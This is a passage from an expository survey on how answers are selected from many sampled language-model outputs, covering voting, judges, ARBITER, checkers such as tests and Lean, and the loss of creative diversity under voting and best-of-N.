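On GSM8K, AgentAuditor recovered 65.4% of the outvoted right answers and lost 2.7% of the right majorities, so it improves accuracy if at least one right answer is outvoted for every 24 right majorities. The judge of whole solutions recovered 6.7% of the outvoted answers and lost 10.4% of the right majorities, so it would help only if outvoted answers were more common than right majorities. Ma and Zhang found that the majority was right on 78.4% of problems and outvoted a right answer on 9.3%. At those proportions, AgentAuditor's GSM8K rates would raise accuracy by about four points, while the judge's would lower it by more than seven.

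The AMC figures are much less certain. AgentAuditor's 91.7% and 81.8% match 11 out of 12 and 9 out of 11, so they may come from only about two dozen questions. Over whole question sets, AgentAuditor beat the vote by 1.0 to 5.7 points. The models tested had at most eight billion parameters, and with the best of them, Qwen2.5-7B, the gain on GSM8K was less than a point. The method also needs solutions that really differ, because if every copy of the model makes the same mistake, the tree has no fork at which to catch it.

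**ARBITER** uses no known answers, no tools and no second model. Cai, Kulik and Choudhury (2026), in *ARBITER*, take the two most common answers among 24 samples and have the same model describe, in one sentence each, how the solutions behind each answer interpret the question. The model then solves the problem again in two ways. In "framed" attempts it first states its own interpretation, and in "guided" attempts it starts from the interpretation behind one of the two answers. Let $b_1$ and $b_2$ be the original votes for the leading answer and its challenger, $f_1$ and $f_2$ their votes among the framed attempts, and $g_1$ and $g_2$ those among the guided ones. The challenger wins if

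$$\log \frac{b_2 + 1}{b_1 + 1} + r_f \log \frac{f_2 + 1}{f_1 + 1} + r_g \log \frac{g_2 + 1}{g_1 + 1} > 0$$

The weights $r_f$ and $r_g$ are the shares of new attempts that gave either of the two answers, so a source that mostly produced other answers counts for less.

In one of Cai and colleagues' examples, the leading answer had 18 original votes and the challenger had 4. The challenger won the framed attempts 13 to 8 and the guided ones 4 to 0. If both weights are 1, the three terms are −1.34, 0.44 and 1.61. They add up to 0.72, and the method switches to the challenger, which is the correct answer.

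Cai and colleagues tested three models on three sets of mathematics questions, 6,267 cases in all. ARBITER changed 168 answers, 78 from wrong to right, 35 from right to wrong and 55 from one wrong answer to another. It corrected about 9% of the wrong votes, a total that includes cases where no right answer was available, and replaced about 0.6% of the right votes with wrong answers. The net gain was 43 cases, or 0.7 percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B gained most, with 3 points on MATH-500, while Qwen3-4B gained nothing on the same problems.

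Most of the other corrections the team tried made the vote worse, including having the model review its answers and ranking solutions by the model's internal activations. ARBITER may succeed because it starts from the vote and rarely departs from it. Its extra attempts use more computation, but on GSM8K a larger vote would not have given the same gain, since a plain vote over 56 samples was no better than one over 24.

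AggLM and AgentAuditor learned from problems with known answers, and the programs in Ma and Zhang's tests got information from running code. ARBITER relied only on further attempts by the same model, which share many of its earlier mistakes. That may be why its gains were smaller, although the three methods also used different models and questions.

### What changes when a checker is available

A checker, unlike a vote, needs only one right answer in the pool. If a model is right 1% of the time, the chance that 300 samples contain at least one right answer for the checker to find is $1 - 0.99^{300}$, or about 95%. The pool has only three right answers on average, so a wrong answer that the model gives clearly more than 1% of the time will almost certainly get more votes. When there is such a wrong answer, the vote's success rate approaches zero as the pool grows, while the checker's approaches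 100%.

The advantage depends on the checker hardly ever accepting a wrong answer. If it accepts every right answer and a fraction $f$ of the wrong ones, and right answers have probability $p$, then the share of accepted answers that are right is

$$\frac{p}{p + (1 - p) f}$$

When 1% of samples are right ($p = 0.01$) and a checker wrongly accepts one in 1,000 wrong answers, an accepted answer has a 91% chance of being right. If the checker wrongly accepts one in 100, that chance falls to 50%. For a problem that the model solves once in 100,000 attempts, about 99% of the answers accepted by even the better checker would be wrong. A proof checker such as Lean is reliable enough to support a search for answers that rare, but most software tests aren't.

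Software tests are still good enough for large gains. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real problems in public software projects, Brown and colleagues counted a repair as successful if it passed the project's tests. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt each and 56% with 250 attempts each. The best published single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. At 2024 prices, five attempts per problem by the DeepSeek model also solved more than one attempt by GPT-4o and cost less in total (29.6% for about $11, compared with 24.0% for $39).

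Some of the tests were unreliable. For 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems, the same repair could pass on one run and fail on the next, though results were similar without those problems. In CodeContests, a set of programming-contest problems, the tests for 35 of 122 problems rejected at least one solution listed as correct. Some of those problems allow several valid outputs, but their tests accept only one.

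A checker also changes which samples are worth generating. Suppose the right answer has probability 0.1% with the usual prompt and 5% with a differently worded one. A hundred samples with the usual prompt have a 10% chance of including it, while 50 with each prompt have a 93% chance. Mixing the prompts therefore helps a lot when a checker picks the answer, but usually not when a vote does, because the right answer still makes up only about 2.5% of the mixed pool.

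Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference*, found this kind of benefit on MBPP, a set of short programming tasks. With GPT-4o-mini and 100 programs per task, adding varied problem-solving advice to the prompt raised coverage from 82% to 90%. Adding irrelevant text didn't help, so the variations have to be relevant to the task. They also concluded from their analysis that this diversity may not improve results under majority voting, and their experiments confirmed it.

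### The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture

An answer can be much easier to check than to find, as a mathematical discovery from July 2026 illustrates. The Jacobian conjecture, which Fortune (2026) traces to work by Ott-Heinrich Keller in 1939, concerns maps that use polynomial formulas to turn $n$ complex numbers into $n$ others. The Jacobian determinant of such a map measures how it stretches space near each point. If the determinant is a nonzero constant, the map can be reversed near every point, and the conjecture was that the map as a whole can then be reversed too.

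Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), gives a map in three dimensions for which this is false:

$$
\begin{aligned}
F_1 &= (1 + z_1 z_2)^3 z_3 + z_2^2 (1 + z_1 z_2)(4 + 3 z_1 z_2) \\
F_2 &= z_2 + 3 z_1 (1 + z_1 z_2)^2 z_3 + 3 z_1 z_2^2 (4 + 3 z_1 z_2) \\
F_3 &= 2 z_1 - 3 z_1^2 z_2 - z_1^3 z_3
\end{aligned}
$$

Checking the counterexample takes two short calculations. The determinant is −2 everywhere, so the map meets the conjecture's condition. But the points $(0, 0, -\tfrac14)$ and $(1, -\tfrac32, \tfrac{13}{2})$ both go to $(-\tfrac14, 0, 0)$, so the map has no inverse. The conjecture is therefore false in three or more dimensions, while the two-dimensional case remains open.

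Such a map is hard to find. For three polynomials of degree seven, the determinant can have about 1,300 terms besides the constant, and all of them have to cancel. Each polynomial has at most 120 coefficients to adjust, so Tao considers it highly unlikely that a brute-force search would have found the map. Mathematicians have since explained the map in terms of multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one. A typical cubic polynomial is a product of three linear factors, and any of the three can serve as the linear polynomial, so three different pairs have the same product.

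Levent Alpöge announced the map on July 20, crediting Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and the AI system Claude Fable with work that led to the answer. Verifications in Lean appeared the same day, and Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz verified the map with the proof checker Isabelle in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026). One valid map refutes the conjecture, however many other attempts fail. The discovery didn't test selectors, though, because it didn't compare a vote, a reward model and a checker on a shared pool of attempts.

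## Creative writing: what choosing the typical costs

A computer can't check whether a short story is good the way it can check a counterexample to a conjecture. Counting votes among samples doesn't help either, because good stories, unlike correct exam answers, don't match each other. If many samples share a plot, that shows only that the model often writes that plot.

Creative work is valued partly for being different from other work. *One Model, Many Modes* (2026) separates the quality of a model's outputs from their diversity (how much they differ from one another) and their novelty (how far each one is from the nearest text in a reference set). A model that always writes the same good but predictable poem has quality without diversity. *Seeing the Hivemind* (2026) measures originality as distance from the centre of the model's usual outputs, so by that measure a selector that returns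 the most central output returns the least original one.

### How often two users get the same idea

Suppose a model has eight equally good ideas for a story. One has a 30% share of its samples and the other seven have 10% each. If two users each take a random sample, the chance that they get the same idea is

$$0.3^2 + 7 \times 0.1^2 = 0.16$$

If ten users each get the mode, they all get the same idea, whereas ten random samples would contain about 5.5 different ideas on average. No single user is worse off, since the ideas are equally good, so only someone who reads several of the stories would notice the lack of variety.

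Studies of writers who use AI have found this combination of individual gain and collective loss. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) describes an experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which readers rated individual AI-assisted stories as more creative, but the stories were more similar to each other. In three studies by Moon, Green and Kushlev, human essays added two to eight times as much variety to the whole collection as GPT-4's essays did.

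Best-of-N can cause the same loss without favouring typical ideas. Suppose a reward model always gives its top score to one of the ideas that each sample has a 10% chance of producing. A pool of 16 samples contains that idea 81% of the time, so two users both receive it 66% of the time. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (2026) argues more generally that people who use the same model to propose and rank ideas make correlated choices.

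### Why raters may prefer familiar text

When asked for a joke about coffee, Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT all gave the same one, about a coffee that got mugged. Zhang, Yu and colleagues report this example in *Verbalized Sampling* (2025) and argue that human ratings are part of the cause. Psychologists have found that people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process. If raters show this preference when they compare a model's outputs, training on their ratings will favour conventional text even when an unusual text is just as good.

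The paper models a rater's reward as true quality plus a bonus for typicality:

$$r(x, y) = r_{\text{true}}(x, y) + \alpha \log p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \text{noise}$$

Here $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability a base model assigns to the text. A base model has learned only to continue text, so its probabilities indicate how conventional a text is. If $\alpha$ is above zero, raters prefer the more conventional of two equally good texts.

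To estimate $\alpha$, the team used HelpSteer, a public set of rated responses. They took 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings and tested whether the more probable response was rated more helpful. The estimate was $0.57 \pm 0.07$ with one base model and $0.65 \pm 0.07$ with another, so raters clearly preferred the more probable responses.

Its cause is less certain. Two equally correct responses can differ in clarity or completeness, and the clearer one may also be more probable. Raters would then be rewarding a real merit that accompanies typicality, rather than typicality itself. They were also rating helpfulness, which is different from how good a poem is.

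As with power sampling, the optimum of training is proportional to $p_{\text{ref}}\, e^{r/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the base model. Putting in the biased reward gives

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\gamma}\, e^{r_{\text{true}}(x, y)/\beta}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

When many texts are equally good, the second factor is the same for all of them, so training only sharpens the base model's probabilities. The HelpSteer estimates can't be used directly in this formula, because they use log-probability per token and the formula uses the log-probability of the whole text.

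### Reward models that share the bias

A reward model trained on such ratings would also learn the typicality bonus, and best-of-N would then apply it when choosing an output. In the illustrative model with Gumbel noise, a score bonus of $d$ multiplies an output's relative chance of winning by $e^d$, so a bonus of $\alpha \log p_{\text{ref}}$ multiplies it by $p_{\text{ref}}^{\alpha}$. This again sharpens the base model's probabilities.

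The table applies this to the eight story ideas, treating each idea as a single text and setting $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to 1.

| How each user gets an idea | Share of the most common idea | Two users share an idea |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample from the base model | 30% | 16% |
| Random sample after training on biased ratings | 56% | 34% |
| Best-of-N from the trained model, with the same bias | 79% | 64% |
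| The mode | 100% | 100% |

Best-of-N is closer here to choosing the mode than to choosing at random, even though its score is meant to reflect quality. It can still favor a better idea, but a rare idea starts at a disadvantage. One of the 10% ideas would need a true quality advantage of $\ln 3$, about 1.1, to match the average score of the 30% idea.

The evidence that real reward models favour typical text is less direct. *RewardBench 2* (2025) compared scores for eight models' outputs on 977 prompts and found that reward models slightly favour text from the base model they were built on. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that scores correlate with how much more probable a text is under certain language models than under others. Both results suggest that familiarity with a style affects the score, but neither shows a general preference for the most common idea.

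Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 responses to open-ended prompts and compared the averages with the scores of six leading reward models. The scores matched the human ratings much less closely among responses that people rated about equally. So a reward model can give clearly different scores to two stories that readers like equally, and best-of-N will pick the higher-scored one. This comparison shows only that the scores are unreliable when people rate responses about equally, though later work sometimes cites the paper as showing that reward models prefer the most common outputs.

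### Asking for several answers with probabilities

With Verbalized Sampling, Zhang and colleagues' remedy, the user asks for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities instead of just one joke. When the user asks for one, the most probable reply is a particular joke. Asking for five makes the most probable reply a list of different jokes, because a plausible list wouldn't repeat the same one.

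The team tested this on 100 prompts each for poems, stories and jokes, with 30 outputs per prompt. The diversity score is 100 minus the average percentage similarity between two outputs' embeddings, so a higher score means more varied outputs. These figures are averages over the models tested.

| Request | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One output at a time | 11.4 | 22.2 | 30.0 |
| Five at once | 18.3 | 29.6 | 58.8 |
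| Five with probabilities | 21.9 | 34.7 | 62.5 |
| Five with probabilities, after reasoning | 25.8 | 38.2 | 62.9 |

Much of the gain comes from asking for a list. A plain request for five jokes gives nearly nine tenths of the improvement that a request with probabilities gives, and for stories it gives about six tenths. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found no clear benefit from asking for probabilities in a different test, in which models listed as many answers to a question as they could. With up to 100 answers from GPT-4o, the plain request covered 92.8% of the possible answers, compared with 77.6% for the original Verbalized Sampling prompt used as a system prompt and 87.2% for a version placed in the user's prompt. With Llama 8B, the user-prompt version covered slightly more than the plain request, at 93.8% to 92.4%.

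Thirty people also rated how much the outputs in each pair differed, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar). Asking for probabilities raised the rating from 1.90 to 2.39 for poems, from 2.74 to 3.06 for stories, and from 1.83 to 3.01 for jokes.

The quality scores came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, not from people. By those scores, the basic version lowered quality by a few points, and by less for larger models. The version that reasons first kept quality about level. If language models favor familiar text, as the raters do, a model judge could score unusual outputs too low, but it could also miss faults that a human reader would notice. Human ratings of both quality and variety on the same outputs would be stronger evidence.

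### How alike the outputs of different models are

Jiang and colleagues also measured how similar models' replies are. They gave 100 open-ended prompts to more than 70 models, took 50 replies to each prompt from every model, and measured the similarity of the replies' embeddings, where 1 is the maximum. For the 25 models they describe in detail, replies from the same model to the same prompt had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the averages ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote identical mottos for a self-help page.

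Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, question what those figures mean. Two replies to the same prompt share a topic, a length and a tone even if their ideas differ, so the 0.11 that is normal for replies to unrelated prompts is a poor baseline for judging a similarity of 0.8. They therefore measured pairs of replies with the same prompt but different ideas, such as one metaphor comparing time to a river and another comparing it to a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them were above 0.8.

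Some of the effect remains under this stricter comparison. In the original data, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety, 61.2% of pairs from the same prompt were above 0.8, two to three times the share among pairs with different ideas. Counting the ideas themselves also shows little variety in replies to the best-known prompt, which asks for a metaphor about time. A river appeared in 80.5% of 750 replies from 15 newer models and in 90.2% of the replies that Jiang and colleagues shared. However, time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics in the re-evaluation.

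Neither study has a human baseline. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so human writers might converge on that metaphor too. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with paid writers but dropped it because they suspected most replies came from language models.

*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) avoids embeddings by asking models for single words. It put 96 requests, such as "Name a tree", to 105 models, eight times each. Oak made up 95% of the trees named. When models were asked just to pick a word, 46% of the answers were "serendipity". That word ranks 113th in everyday frequency among the 122 words they gave, so a preference for common words doesn't explain the result.

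Parikh could compare the models' answers with people's first answers in published surveys for 20 categories. On average, the most common answer in a category made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the people's. Only 31% of people named oak first when asked for trees. The tasks weren't identical, because the people were listing as many examples as they could. They were also all American undergraduates from around 2004, and a sample with a wider range of ages and countries would probably have given more varied answers.

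Models' answers stay concentrated even when the prompt asks for something unusual. In an earlier version of the census, 44 models were asked for an unusual fruit and answered durian 44% of the time and rambutan 34%.

### Narrowing from training and narrowing from selection

None of these measurements used a selector, so the sameness was already in the samples, and training is one source of it. Parikh tested several open models at successive stages of training and found that supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example replies, moved them most towards the common answers. For the 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3.1, this stage raised the share of answers that matched the most common one from 23% to 54%. The later stages, which use preferences and rewards, raised it only to 57%.

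This is evidence against the theory that raters' taste is the main cause, because training uses raters' comparisons only after supervised fine-tuning. But the example replies used in fine-tuning may be conventional too, and part of the jump comes from the model learning to answer at all. Some studies that Parikh cites use other measures and find that the main loss of variety happens in the preference stage. Results for single words may also not hold for stories.

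The wording of the request also affects how varied the answers are. In *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026), Parikh asked for the word in JSON, a format that software reads, and the share of answers that were "serendipity" rose from 41% to 64% with the same models and sampling settings.

The census also gives a rough measure of the effect of selection. Parikh scored each model by its answers' average surprisal, which is higher when other models rarely give the same answers. Parikh then rescored each model using only its most frequent answer in each category, which amounts to a majority vote over its eight samples. The score of WizardLM-2, whose answers vary widely, fell from 3.04 bits to 1.95, so its answers became about twice as common among the other models. Claude Fable 5 stayed at about 1.8 bits because it repeats its unusual answers. For example,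 it named gouda as a cheese in all eight runs, so the vote kept that answer. A vote therefore removes variety that comes from random sampling but keeps the answers a model gives consistently.

Few experiments apply voting, MBR or best-of-N to longer creative texts and measure both quality and variety. *StoryAlign* (2026) used best-of-N to choose among 16 stories for each of about 100 premises. People judged the choice of its reward model, which was trained to judge stories, to be the worse one in fewer than 30% of comparisons with other reward models' choices. That supports best-of-N for quality, but doesn't show how alike the chosen stories were. In Ahmed and Elafifi's tests, choosing the most central answer hardly improved quality on open-ended prompts, which included stories.

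*Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models* (2025) did measure variety after best-of-N. With pools of two, the ratio of distinct words to total words across the test set didn't fall, and it rose slightly for Llama-3.1-8B. But a pool of two allows very little selection. The measure also covers replies to different prompts, so it wouldn't show whether everyone who asked for a lighthouse story got the same plot.

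### Selecting for difference as well as quality

When a user wants several outputs, a selector can score the set instead of each text. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) does this with a determinantal point process, a probability model that favours sets whose members are both good and unlike each other. In its standard form, the weight of a pair with qualities $q_1$ and $q_2$ and similarity $s$ is

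$$q_1^2\, q_2^2\, (1 - s^2)$$

Suppose stories A, B and C have qualities of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.7. B is nearly a copy of A, with a similarity of 0.95, while C's similarity to A is 0.3. The pair A and B gets a weight of 0.057, and the pair A and C gets 0.361. The rule is therefore about six times as likely to return A with C as A with B, although B is better than C. A parameter sets how much difference matters relative to quality.

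Variety can also help in choosing which outputs to improve. In *Budgeted Subset Refinement for Execution-Aware LLM Research Ideation* (2026), generating research ideas and reranking them produced no strong, non-duplicate ideas. Having the model improve the ideas helped, and improving a varied subset worked better than improving all of them because many were similar.

A selector can only choose from the outputs in its pool, so it helps to make the pool more varied first. *Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation* (2026) found that telling models to diverge from what others would produce made ideas more varied with almost no extra compute, while automatic quality scores held steady or rose. Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, had models reason in another language before answering in English. For Qwen3-8B, the share of distinct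 answers rose from 28.6% to 36.0% on average, and a model judge's quality score fell by one point out of 100.

These methods treat each request separately, so they can't tell that thousands of other users have already received the same idea. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, add a memory. They studied names because language models reuse a few of them, such as Elara and Elias, and a program can count them. Their experiments produced 44,782 stories in four languages from 20 models. The method has four steps:

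1. The model writes a story with placeholders instead of names.
2. It proposes five sets of names and states a probability for each.
3. The software looks up how often each name has appeared, both in the model's ordinary stories and in the current run. It takes the larger share as the name's score and adds up the scores in each set.
4. It picks set $i$, with stated probability $\hat{p}_i$ and total score $s_i$, with a probability proportional to $\hat{p}_i\, e^{-\lambda s_i}$.

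Suppose each set has one name. The model gives Elara a probability of 0.5 and an unused name a probability of 0.2, but 20% of earlier characters are named Elara. With $\lambda = 10$, the weights are $0.5\,e^{-2} \approx 0.07$ for Elara and 0.2 for the unused name, so the unused name is about three times as likely to be chosen. A stricter version takes the most probable set in which every name has a share below 2%.

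With ordinary prompting, two characters drawn from a model's stories had the same name 7.3% of the time on average. The strict version lowered this to 0.4% but used 3.3 times as many tokens. Even without the memory ($\lambda = 0$), drawing one of the proposed sets at random according to the stated probabilities cut repetition by 89%, compared with 95% for the strict version.

Banning each model's 20 favourite names worked less well, because the models found new favourites, such as Hemlock, which Gemma 3 27B used 44 times. The ban also pushed models towards invented names. The share of names in English stories that appear in official records fell from 52% to 20%, compared with 44% under the strict version.

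There is little evidence that readers benefit. Three people, one of them an author of the study, compared pairs of stories without knowing which method produced each one. They found the names in the strict version more natural than those in the ordinary version in six of the eight comparisons that weren't ties. But they judged the ordinary story more creative in seven of ten. With so few comparisons, both results could be due to chance.
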